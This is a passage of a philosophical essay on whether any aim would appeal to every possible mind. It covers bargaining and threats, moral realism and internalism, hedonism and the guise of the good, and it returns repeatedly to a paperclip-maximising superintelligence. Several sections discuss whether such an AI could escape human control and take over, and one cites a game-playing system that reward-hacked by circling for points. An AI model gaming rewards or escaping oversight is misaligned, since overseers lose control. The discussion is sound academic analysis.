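Agents can also use threats to get better terms. If Anna refuses to cooperate, she can still make 1 unit of progress a day by herself. But if Ben threatens to undo all of it every night, she might agree to work on the statue every day in exchange for him working on the boat one day in four. That gives her an average of 0.75 units a day, which is better than nothing but less than she would have made alone on the island.

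Gauthier tried to rule out such deals by saying that nobody may bargain from an advantage gained by making others worse off. He argued that people have no reason to keep a forced bargain once the force is gone. This gives Ben a good reason not to rely on threats if he will one day lose his power over Anna, but not if he can keep it.

Critch argues that distant civilisations would condemn using threats to seize another civilisation's resources, for much the same reasons they would condemn stealing. *Acausal normalcy* adds that civilisations could promote some norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. A boycott might deter a civilisation that needed the trade, but a self-sufficient one could ignore it.

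### Which other agents exist

The norms that distant agents would agree on depend on who those agents are. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* imagined that most civilisations in the multiverse might, for some unknown reason, hate logarithmic spirals. There would then be a norm against such spirals, and humanity would be breaking it unknowingly.

Readers of *Schelling Goodness* thought that even the norm against stealing might depend on what most civilisations are like. A civilisation might forbid stealing among its own members but approve of stealing from outsiders. Another might consist of countless agents that all serve one central superintelligence. They could take resources from one another whenever that was more efficient, and might never ask whether stealing was wrong. Critch replied to the first example that groups also belong to larger systems, which theft can damage in the same way.

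To make the result depend less on the choice of population, Critch suggests starting with any reasonably general population and asking its members which populations they would consider general. One could then average their answers and repeat the process with the new population. Critch suspects that "stealing is bad" would hold at every stage, but doesn't claim to have shown this.

Oesterheld's compromise has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose the population is one rescuer and one wrecker with equal weights. Their utilities always add up to 1, so the compromise ranks saving everyone and drowning everyone equally. For any possible agent that maximises expected utility, one can describe another with the opposite preferences. If all of them counted equally, each would cancel out its opposite, and the compromise would rank every option the same. It can rank one option above another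 only if some agents are more common than others or carry more weight. Oesterheld looks to biological and cultural evolution for clues about which values are common, but these are clues about the agents that happen to exist, not about all possible agents.

### Morality or a policy

Oesterheld imagines a group of sadists who enjoy nothing but torturing. Each has to choose between some hours of torturing for himself and a larger total for the others. If they reason alike, cooperating is the superrational choice, but it increases the total amount of torture, so the morally right choice would be to defect. Agents can therefore cooperate perfectly with one another while behaving terribly towards everyone else.

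Superrationality sometimes looks like morality. It can require agents to treat others as they would like others to treat them, even in secret and without hope of repayment, and the writer Gary Drescher argues that it is the basis of morality. Oesterheld disagrees, because superrationality is only a way for agents to get more of what they already want. Similarly, an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain might have behaved like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment, without being devout.

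Gauthier's constrained maximiser behaves differently from a clever egoist, because she keeps her word even when she could gain by breaking it. But her reason for being disposed to do this is that it serves her other aims, so on Gauthier's account she would have no reason to keep the disposition if people could no longer recognise it.

Bostrom raises the possibility that the norms of a cosmic host, or idealised versions of them, are part of what makes moral claims true. In that case an agent that followed them would be doing the right thing whatever its motive. He also mentions ordinary moral reasons to defer to others. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger who wants it shut may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to get his way. His reason is to respect the other passengers' wishes, and he needn't have derived it from any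 bargain.

None of these arguments makes cooperation appealing for its own sake. Wei Dai left bargains out of the six positions on what one should value. *Acausal normalcy* allows that some beings may come to value a norm for itself while others follow it only because it is useful. On the island, Anna carves the statue because Ben is building her boat. If he hurt his hands and couldn't work, she would stop carving and go back to the beach.

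## Moral truth, pleasure and pain as universal motives

If Ben's statue were good in itself, and seeing this were enough to make anyone want it finished, Anna would carve it without a bargain. Philosophers have proposed that moral truth might attract minds in this way, moving anyone who came to know it. They have also proposed pleasure and relief from pain, because people seem able to feel their value directly.

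### Mackie's objective values

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie described what a moral truth with this power would have to be like. His model was Plato's Form of the Good, an eternal reality outside anyone's mind. As Mackie reads Plato, philosopher-kings can have unchecked power because, knowing the Good, they know what to do and will do it, whatever else they may want. An objective good would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so anyone acquainted with it would seek it, and not just because they happened to be the kind of being that wants such things.

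Mackie thought that people who make moral judgements claim that objective values exist, and that these claims are all false. *The Argument from Queerness* distinguishes two sides of his argument. The metaphysical side is that such values would be unlike anything else in the world, and the epistemological side is that people would need a special faculty to detect them. Rocks near a harbour can make a captain change course, but only because the captain wants to keep the ship afloat. An objective value would have to make the captain change course without relying on any such desire.

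Something can be strange and still exist. Physicists have accepted some very strange things because they had no better explanation of their experiments. But Mackie thinks we can explain people's moral convictions without supposing that objective values cause them.

Mackie, like Kant, points out that everyone might value the same thing without that value being objective. If objective values exist, a person could come to care about something new simply by finding something out, whereas if they don't, the person's feelings would have to change too. This makes moral truth an attractive candidate for a shared motive, because facts are the same for everyone and very different minds could discover the same ones.

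However, a value need not move everyone who comes across it. McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, calls the opposite view "crazy" and says Mackie's real target is the claim that a value would move anyone who recognised it, barring weakness of will and the like. Some beings may be blind to values, but this doesn't show that values are unreal, just as the existence of colour-blind people doesn't show that nothing is red. This is a good defence of objective values, but it means that some minds might find nothing appealing in what is good.

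### Three premises that have to be true together

Suppose someone hopes that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips once it understood morality. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this requires three things:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
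3. Any such agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of three claims: there is a moral truth, intelligence is enough to find it, and knowing it guarantees acting on it. If the first claim were false, a paperclip maximiser would have no moral truth to discover. If the second were false, it might never learn that it was doing wrong. If the third were false, it might learn this and keep making paperclips.

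The claim about action is much stronger than motivational internalism, which requires only some motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that understanding what morality requires would override every other motive. So even if internalism is true, the machine could be somewhat reluctant to kill people and still turn them into paperclips.

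Even that reluctance would matter, because if every possible mind felt a faint pull towards sparing people for its own sake, the answer to the question about appeal would be yes. Weak internalism could explain that pull, but only in minds that make the judgement, so a mind too simple to have moral beliefs would not feel it.

Internalism also fits awkwardly with the belief in moral facts. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Even if the same people answered both questions, as few as 7% might hold both views. A well-known argument, set out by the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, shows why the two are hard to combine:

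1. Anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate people nor produce anything that does.
3. Moral judgements are therefore not beliefs.

If moral judgements are not beliefs, they don't describe moral facts that a mind could discover. A realist who accepts internalism will therefore usually hold that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. The objection is that beliefs and desires respond differently to the world. If Anna believes it is dry outside and sees rain, she should give up the belief, but the rain gives her no reason to stop wanting it to be dry. A belief that motivated by itself would seem to have to respond in both ways, and it is unclear how one mental state could.

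Margaret Little replies that a single state could be a belief about one thing and a desire for another. A kind person might believe that someone's suffering ought to end and, in the same state of mind, desire that it end. This explains how a moral belief could motivate. To establish a universal motive, one would also have to show that no mind could have the belief without the desire.

### The amoralist

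An amoralist is someone who seems to make moral judgements but doesn't care about them at all. If such a person is possible, internalism is false, at least in its simplest form.

Amoralists, who make moral judgements without being motivated by them, seem odd. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues observe in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* that people are likely to doubt the sincerity of someone who says that eating meat is wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it. Motives also tend to change when moral opinions do. If Jones has been protesting outside an abortion clinic and a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible, we would expect her to stop. Internalists have a simple explanation for this, that being motivated is part of making a moral judgement.

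Externalists, who think the connection is contingent, can say instead that Jones wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Michael Smith objected that good people care directly about their friends or about justice, and that someone who cared only about doing the right thing would be making a fetish of morality. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that a good person can have both motives. Someone might help a stranger out of a desire to be moral and then come to care about the stranger directly. If she is right, the reliable connection in Jones could come from a desire that is common among humans but that other minds might lack.

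Internalists often say that amoralists don't mean what they say. A criminal hoping for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. But this doesn't explain the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a woman who works to help the sick and poor for 20 years because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, although she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and it would be strange to say that she no longer understands the word "ought".

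Some internalists respond that a moral judgement has to be connected to motivation somewhere, perhaps in the woman's own past or in her community, but need not motivate her now. Others add conditions about the person's state of mind because, as *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* explains, someone with apathy, depression or psychopathy might judge that they are required to do something and feel no motivation to do it. These changes make internalism easier to believe, but less useful for finding a motive in every mind. If moral judgements move only psychologically normal people, the theory implies nothing about whether they would move a paperclip maximiser.

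Adina Roskies looked for real amoralists among people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral claims agree with other people's. But they often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual change in the skin's electrical conductance when they see something emotionally charged. Roskies takes this as evidence that their moral beliefs do not motivate them. Critics reply that the patients may be motivated after all, or may not fully understand moral concepts. More tests might settle whether the patients are motivated, but not whether a judgement that doesn't motivate the person making it counts as a moral judgement.

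Dung argues that internalism would be little comfort even if its strong form were true. Strong internalists can accept that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics, declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. They would say that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

One could object that a machine without genuine moral judgements lacks some knowledge, and so is less intelligent than it could be. But if nobody can have that knowledge without being moved by it, a brilliant planner might be unable to acquire it, as Bostrom argued. Internalism would then make it more likely that moral knowledge motivates, but less likely that every intelligent mind can acquire it.

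### Whether greater intelligence would bring better aims

Intelligence may include more than skill at reaching one's goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to given ends, from general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. People can reconsider their goals. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A machine with greater general intelligence should also be able to reconsider its goals.

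Müller and Cannon use this distinction against a common argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They think the claim that AI could escape human control is about general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the two claims can't be combined to show that a superintelligence with terrible goals would take over.

Häggström replies that an agent can be able to reconsider its goals and still keep them, because it needs some standard for comparing them. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so Bostrom's reason for keeping its current goal would usually apply.

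Müller and Cannon also imagine a machine that wants only to win at Go. In the usual stories about AI, such a machine might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why it would not also think that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström answers that it could consider this thought without accepting it, because intelligent agents avoid false beliefs. If "utility" means games of Go won, the thought is false as long as killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may agree that killing everyone would reduce it, but it doesn't care about that kind of utility.

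Häggström admits that part of this defence is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that another goal was worthier. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for this reason would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. His reply assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal of any kind, which believers in the Tall Order deny. So it shows how a paperclip maximiser could reflect without changing its goal, but it can't rule out a moral truth that would change that goal.

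Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we ask how many different goals an agent could end up with after revising its own. The orthogonality thesis suggests a vast number and the Tall Order suggests one, but there might be a few.

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) offered a more empirical reason to expect intelligent minds to be moral. Psychopaths have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, and Railton suggested that learning to respond to the ethical features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence might depend on each other. If so, artificial systems with high general intelligence might normally respond to ethical features too, and engineers could not easily remove this ability without damaging the systems' other abilities. In an essay about the 2024 paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the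 Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception.

Such evidence is hard to apply to other kinds of mind. Children learn about ethics and the world at the same time, among people whose approval they want. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and in danger themselves. Railton's claim is about what would normally happen, and he doesn't say that a superintelligence without morality is impossible.

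Dung's main objection is that skill at moral reasoning is not the same as wanting to be moral. This objection is weaker against Railton than against Müller and Cannon, because if minds could learn certain things only by caring about others, they would acquire the motive along with the ability. Dung accepts that such an argument could work, but thinks current AI is evidence against it. Engineers can train systems to become extremely good at maximising many different rewards, including pointless ones. One system trained on a video game learned to go round in circles collecting rewards instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the full range of abilities of a superintelligence.

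### Agreement after ideal reflection

Derek Parfit hoped that people would agree about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and reflected without distorting influences. In *On What Matters* (2011) he tried to show that such agreement was closer than it seemed. Followers of Kant, consequentialists (who judge acts by their results) and contractualists (who look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) appear to disagree deeply. Parfit compared them to people climbing the same mountain from different sides, and argued that the best versions of their theories imply the same conclusions about which acts are wrong.

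Distorting influences are hard to identify without assuming the answer. If Caligula heard all the arguments and still saw nothing wrong with torture, we could say his cruelty had distorted his judgement. But if we say this about everyone who disagrees, agreement under ideal conditions is true by definition. The three theories also all came from human moral thought, so their agreement would be weak evidence about aliens or machines. And Parfit thought people could have reasons that did not move them, so he could accept that someone might agree about what matters and not care.

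Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this gap between agreement and motivation in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether humanity will use its future well. They think people's agreement today gives little reason to expect more agreement later. Nearly everyone values health, but partly because it is useful for so many purposes. People also haven't reflected very much, so their views may not have had time to diverge, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but not after 100 miles.

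Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are moral facts, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But they also think people are less likely to want to act on those beliefs, because the truth may seem strange or even alien. If internalism is correct, people may avoid learning moral facts that would make them act against their own interests, as some people avoid being lectured about charity. If externalism is correct, they may learn the facts and ignore them.

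If there are no moral facts, what each person regards as right may be much closer to what they already want. But then there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to end up agreeing. They might even disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much weight to give their first intuitions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that people want to follow their more reflective selves. Suppose someone is buying a birthday present for their partner and suspects that, after long and careful thought, they would conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's. Many people wouldn't give the money to the stranger instead, even if they thought the conclusion was correct. This argument concerns what is likely among humans and their descendants, but the problem is greater for minds that may not care about being moral.

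Even people who agreed to produce as much pleasure as possible might disagree about which experiences are best. According to Forethought's essay, if there are no moral facts, nothing about the experiences themselves would settle the disagreement. Some hedonists, who think pleasure is the only thing good in itself, believe value is part of what pleasure feels like.

### The felt quality of pleasure

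Someone who burns a hand doesn't seem to need a special faculty to discover that the pain is bad. Sharon Hewitt (later Sharon Hewitt Rawlette) builds a theory of value on this observation in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008). She argues that all pleasant experiences share a quality that only the word "goodness" describes accurately, and that all unpleasant ones share a quality of badness. She thinks people get their concepts of good and bad from feeling these qualities, much as they get the concept of yellow from seeing yellow things.

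On this view, value is an ordinary part of experience, so Mackie looked for it in the wrong place. Value is also objective in one sense, because whether an experience has the quality doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Neil Sinhababu similarly holds, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, that introspection is a reliable way to learn what one's experience is like, and that people learn through it that pleasure is good. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, he adds that moral disagreement is so widespread that people should give up all their moral beliefs except the belief that pleasure is good and those that follow from it.

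The philosopher G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant, but it seems to be a real question. Hewitt replies that people who ask it are usually thinking about whether something is good overall. The pleasure of a drug might be good in itself but lead to a miserable addiction.

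Joe Carlsmith thinks the argument from direct acquaintance with pleasure's value is bad. If the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, it is hard to see how feeling the pleasure could reveal it. Hewitt avoids this difficulty by identifying the value with the felt quality. But then looking inward reveals only what the feeling is like. It doesn't obviously reveal that anyone ought to produce more of it, especially in other people.

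### Pain that people don't mind

People can even feel pain without wanting it to stop. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a condition now known as pain asymbolia, which can follow brain damage. Unlike people who can't feel pain at all, patients say they feel it when a doctor pricks or pinches them, but they don't seem to mind. They may smile or laugh, and they often make little effort to pull away.

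If these patients feel pain in the usual sense, pain doesn't move everyone who feels it. Defenders of hedonism can reply that ordinary pain includes both a sensation and its unpleasantness, and that the patients feel only the sensation. The philosopher Nikola Grahek explained the condition in roughly this way. If so, the patients aren't an exception to Hewitt's theory, which is about the unpleasantness.

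This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the claim about motivation less informative. If "unpleasant" means "felt in a way that makes one want it to stop", then by definition everyone who has an unpleasant feeling wants it to stop. If it means a felt quality that doesn't include any desire, someone might feel it without wanting it to stop, so the claim that all minds dislike it would need some other support.

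Colin Klein explains asymbolia differently. The patients often ignore other threats to their bodies too, so he suggests that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the way that normally makes pain matter. On this account, pain moves people only because they care about their bodies in this way, so a mind that had never done so could feel pain and be as indifferent to it as these patients are.

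Each explanation has some support, and the condition is too rare to rely on heavily. But a claim about every possible mind must cover rare cases, and the patients clearly have minds. A hedonist can still say that unpleasant feelings, unlike mere pain sensations, repel whoever has them.

### Minds that feel neither good nor bad

Some minds might have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes two kinds that AI might produce, one with conscious experiences that never feel good or bad, and one that plans and acts in sophisticated ways but has no conscious experience. Neither could learn the value of pleasure by feeling it.

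Whether unfeeling beings would find anything appealing depends on what wanting is. On a purely behavioural account, wanting something means being motivated to do what one believes will bring it about. An unfeeling machine that worked steadily to produce paperclips could then want paperclips, and if it had no further purpose, it would want them for their own sake.

Mogensen thinks there is another kind of wanting, which involves a positive emotion or something like it. Someone may go to a boring meeting without being forced to, and yet truthfully say that they don't want to go, because they have no positive feeling about it. The behavioural account would still count them as wanting to go. If only the emotional kind of wanting counted as finding something appealing, a being without emotions would find nothing appealing.

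A defender of pleasure could accept this and limit the claim to beings with feelings, but it would then leave out some agents that pursue their own aims. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that a being could be autonomous, and matter morally for that reason, without having any welfare. Even if neither account of wanting fits every case, both imply that an unfeeling being would not want pleasure merely because it feels good to others. Such a being could want paperclips instead if the behavioural account is right, but would want nothing on the emotional account.

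### From one's own pain to anyone's

Suppose every mind with feelings wanted its own pain to stop. Anna and Ben would each want their own pain to end, so if they had only one dose of morphine, they would be in the same position as with the raft. They would share an aim only if each of them cared about pain no matter who felt it.

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that everyone has a reason to want pain to stop, no matter who feels it. Someone in severe pain wants relief because of how the pain feels, with little thought about who is feeling it. A creature with no idea of itself as one individual among others could find pain just as awful. Nagel concludes that pain is bad in itself, and that this gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so.

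He imagines waking up in a hospital after a fire, badly burned and wanting morphine. The patient in the next bed, who is also in pain, says he hopes they will both get some. Hardly anyone would find this hope puzzling. But it would be puzzling if pain gave a reason only to the person who felt it, because the other patient would then have no reason to care, unless the groaning was keeping him awake.

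The example makes the egoist's position look very strange, but sympathy could also explain the hope. A creature may hate its pain without thinking of it as its own, but the pain that moves it is still its own. A newborn baby has no idea whose hunger it feels, yet it cries because of its own hunger and not because of the hunger of a baby in another room.

Hewitt, whose dissertation Nagel supervised, thinks it would be arbitrary to count some people's good and bad experiences and ignore others'. If an experience is bad because of how it feels, and Ben's feels just like Anna's, both are equally bad. Anna can accept this and still ask why she should care equally about both. She would feel her own pain whether it came on Tuesday or Wednesday, but she won't feel Ben's. If bad experiences are by definition ones that everyone has a reason to prevent, she can't deny that she should care equally about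 both. But she could then doubt that she had learned, just by feeling pain, that it was bad in that sense.

Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, tries to reach a universal value without starting from reasons for action. The argument concerns what should please all possible beings that can feel pleased or displeased and that take these feelings to be about something objective:

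1. Something is good if and only if it should please all of them.
2. It should please them if and only if it makes their pleasure an accurate representation of it.
3. It makes the pleasure of all of them accurate if and only if it is itself pleasure.
4. Pleasure is therefore the good.

The third step compares feelings with pictures. A portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, and Sinhababu thinks a pleasant feeling such as hope is accurate if its object is pleasant too. But a feeling may not have to resemble its object, since a fear of ice needn't be cold to be justified. Sinhababu says no naturalistic standard other than resemblance would make everyone's pleasure accurate about a single thing. That gives someone who already believes in a universal value a reason to accept the standard, but someone who doubts there is such a value can reject both.

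Sinhababu also asks what people should hope for if they don't know who they are. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander in front of it. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 1 in 6 chance of dying if the bystander is pushed, and a 5 in 6 chance otherwise. So both selfish and unselfish people should hope for the push. But the bystander loses his selfish reason to hope for it once he knows who he is.

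Sinhababu's conclusion is about what should please all these beings, and doesn't imply that pleasure in the world actually appeals to every mind. Sinhababu says that no unified set of things pleases them all. Caligula would presumably be among those who feel the wrong way. He might know exactly how much pain hurts, even agree that it is bad, and like causing it for that reason.

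## What counts as a mind, and how far that limits its desires

A paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to a universal aim only if it has a mind and really wants paperclips. In Yudkowsky's example, an engineer can make a transistor output any voltage, but outputting a voltage is not the same as having a desire. Some philosophers think the concepts of mind and desire rule out wanting certain things. If so, a system that pursued those things would not want them, even if it looked like an agent.

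### Making sense of a stranger

Suppose Anna watches the robot that washed up on her island. Every day at noon it walks into the stream. Perhaps it wants to cool down and believes the water is cold. But it would do the same if it wanted to overheat and believed the water was boiling. Anna could credit it with almost any desire by adjusting the beliefs she attributes to it.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter can get past this problem only by assuming that the stranger is largely reasonable by the interpreter's own standards. Anna has to assume that the robot mostly believes what its surroundings make evident, and mostly wants things that it makes sense to want. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought that if a creature could not be largely reasonable by an interpreter's standards, it would have no beliefs or desires to discover.

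This is a serious argument against minds that are strange in every respect, but a paperclip maximiser is strange only in what it wants. It knows that wire bends, that factories need electricity and that people may switch it off, and it takes sensible means to its end. Charity even favours attributing the odd desire to it. If Anna insisted that the machine really wanted money, she would have to attribute a great many foolish beliefs to it to explain why it spent every penny on wire and never sold a paperclip.

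Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* sets out a related view held by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are whatever states play roughly the roles that people's everyday understanding of one another gives them. Those roles include acting sensibly on one's desires, but they require only approximate rationality. People label the states with contents, much as they label temperatures with numbers. If one system of beliefs and desires normally causes more coffee-seeking than another, we should, other things being equal, label it as giving coffee a higher utility. By that standard, we can easily label a machine that keeps seeking paperclips as giving paperclips a high utility.

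More than one description of a person's desires may fit their behaviour, so Lewis added that some desires are more eligible than others. An interpreter should presume that people want a long life, rather than that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, has a similarly ineligible preference. But someone could still have an ineligible desire if enough of what they said and did conflicted with the simpler reading. Parfit's man would provide such evidence whenever he moved an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday and explained why.

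Eligibility doesn't favour kindness over cruelty either. "That the castaways drown" is no more contrived than "that the castaways survive", so the wrecker's desire is as eligible as the rescuer's. Lewis also thought interpreters should look for attitudes that would be reasonable in someone who had lived the subject's life. This principle counts against crediting an ordinary person with a basic desire for paperclips, but it may support crediting a machine with one if its training rewarded nothing else.

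According to Elliott, Lewis accepted that our everyday understanding settles little about rare cases. So there may be no fact about whether some very odd beings want anything. That would make it unclear which beings a claim about "every possible mind" covers, but a machine that plans well and learns from its mistakes doesn't seem to be a borderline case.

### The saucer of mud

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud. If he wanted it to make a pot, we would understand him. But Anscombe thought we could not make sense of his wanting it if he had no use for it, didn't enjoy it and couldn't say what else was desirable about it. She also described someone who hunts out every green book in the house and spreads them on the roof "for no particular reason".

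Her view is a version of the guise of the good, the claim that people desire something, or at least do it intentionally, only if they see some good in it. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, defends it by comparing desire with belief. To believe something is to take it to be true, which is why it sounds odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Similarly, to intend something may be to take it to be good. A losing squash player might want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet while knowing there would be nothing good about it. Tenenbaum compares this to an optical illusion. Hitting the opponent can still look good to the player, just as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

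Even if the guise of the good is correct, it doesn't give all agents a common aim. Orsi explains in *The Guise of the Good* that "the good" stands for whatever an agent finds worthwhile, not the object of a master desire behind all the others. Caligula can see good in torture, and a saint in mercy. The guise of the good would limit what minds can want only if there were things that no mind could see as good.

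Anscombe did limit what an agent can want. Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her as saying that the good an agent has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", even if the thing the agent wants doesn't have it. Caligula could pass this test by mentioning pleasure. A paperclip maximiser that took no pleasure in paperclips and didn't find them beautiful would fail it, because all it could say in their favour is that they were paperclips.

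If a mind that wants paperclips added that paperclips are good, nobody would understand it any better. Setiya rejects the guise of the good in *Reasons without Rationalism*, and has also argued that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible. Boswell, in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, replies that this objection works only because the view's defenders have not yet spelled out their theory of intelligibility.

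Spelling it out may not help with alien minds, though. If an agent can see anything at all as good, the theory excludes no desires. If the theory counts only the forms of good that people recognise, someone has to explain why every possible mind would recognise the same ones.

### Radio Man and a programmed goal

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, with no further aim such as hearing music or news or avoiding silence. Quinn used Radio Man to support the guise of the good, though people sometimes take the example for a counterexample. He argued that a bare disposition like this gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, and so can't make sense of what he does.

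Many philosophers would still say that he wants the radios on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held account of desire is the behavioural one, on which a disposition to act is enough.

How Radio Man responds to a radio that doesn't work would help show whether he has a desire. If he turns the knob and wanders off, he may have only a complicated reflex. If he checks the plug, buys batteries and borrows a screwdriver, he is using his beliefs to bring about a particular result, and it is hard to explain his behaviour without saying that he wants that result. He would then have a desire, though one that other people can't sympathise with.

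An engineer could write the same goal directly into a machine. Suppose a program predicts how many radios would be playing under each plan open to it, then carries out the plan with the highest count. It would buy batteries too. In one way people would understand this machine better than they understand each other, because they could point to the line of code its goal came from, but they still couldn't say what the machine found appealing about having radios playing.

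Whether the guise of the good excludes the machine depends on what "seeing as good" requires. Tenenbaum distinguishes two answers. On the first, wanting something requires believing that it is good. The machine may have no such belief, but then small children and animals would have no desires either, or at least not the same kind as adults. Tenenbaum prefers the second answer, that taking something to be good is part of the attitude of wanting it and doesn't require the concept of goodness. Orsi reports Tenenbaum's suggestion that even a being without that concept can conceive of something as good if it moves in the right way from initial attractions to settled choices. A machine that weighed its options and settled on one might do that, and so satisfy the guise of the good while caring only about radios.

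### Wanting what is bad

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, argues that desire doesn't aim at the good in the way that belief aims at the truth. Someone who imagines rain pictures it as falling, as does someone who believes it is raining, but only the believer is trying to get the weather right. Velleman accepts that people who desire something regard it as something to bring about, but denies that they must be trying to get right whether it is worth bringing about. Similarly, a list headed "Things to buy" may record what a household needs, or someone may have written it to make a lottery ticket more exciting. Velleman thinks desire aims only at the attainable. People can wish they had been born in another century, but they can't desire it, because they know it is impossible.

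Young children also want things long before they have any idea of what is worth wanting. Velleman asks how anyone could teach them that idea except by correcting desires they already have.

One of Velleman's examples is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought we could understand this if Satan saw goodness as slavish and valued the freedom of refusing to submit. Velleman replies that someone who pursues evil for the sake of liberty is still pursuing something good, which makes him "a rather sappy Satan". In Velleman's view, the real Satan wants evil while knowing it is evil.

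In another of Velleman's examples, a man in despair smashes crockery because doing so seems utterly worthless to him. If it seemed a good thing to do, even for someone in despair, he would avoid it. He isn't trying to feel better, since he finds the idea of trying absurd.

Tenenbaum doubts that Milton's Satan wants badness as such, because he shows no interest in foul food, badly played music or boring activities. This is a good point about Satan, but it doesn't prove that nobody could want those things too. In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz defends the guise of the good while discussing people who do things because those things are bad. On Orsi's account, Raz thought that such people don't really act for reasons, but are non-rationally attracted to contrariness. Orsi points out that this attraction seems to be at least partly a desire. So Raz's defence may work for a claim about acting for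 reasons, but Satan would still want what is bad.

David Sussman suggested that perverse agents undermine their own agency, because refusing to justify themselves cuts them off from the social life that sustains it. Orsi asks whether there could be a thriving community of perverse agents. Even if there couldn't, a being that slowly destroys its capacity to act still has desires until that capacity is gone.

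Setiya argues against the guise of the good without relying on unusual characters. To act intentionally, people may have to know what they are doing and why, but the "why" is only the reason that explains the action. Someone could know that reason and know that it is a bad one. Tenenbaum answers that people can see that someone else's belief rests on poor evidence, but can't normally form a belief on evidence they consider inadequate. Perhaps they can't act for reasons they consider bad either. But this reply depends on action resembling belief in the respect that Velleman disputes, so it won't persuade anyone who finds the man with the crockery believable.

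### Logical aliens

A being might also reason by different rules. Philosophers call such beings logical aliens. The principle of charity limits how alien they could be. A being that once refused to infer B from "if A, then B" and A would seem stubborn. But if it never made such inferences and never saw any need to, an interpreter would have little reason to say that it believed "if A, then B".

The philosopher Elijah Millgram uses the term for people. He argues that specialists in different fields have developed such different standards of argument that they can no longer assess one another's reasoning. In *Segmented Agency* (2013), he also argues that most moral philosophers share a mistaken conception of agency. Elsewhere he compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Programmers invent new styles to solve new problems, so it would be silly to argue about which style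 is metaphysically necessary. Millgram thinks that people likewise invent ways of organising their actions, and that philosophers should ask which ones would be worth having.

He contrasts human beings with an imaginary species he calls Piltdown Man. Its members identify their surroundings at birth, load a suitable program and run it until they die. They herd yaks if they are born in the mountains and fish if they are born by the sea. Humans can replace their programs, so a comics inker can become a travel agent.

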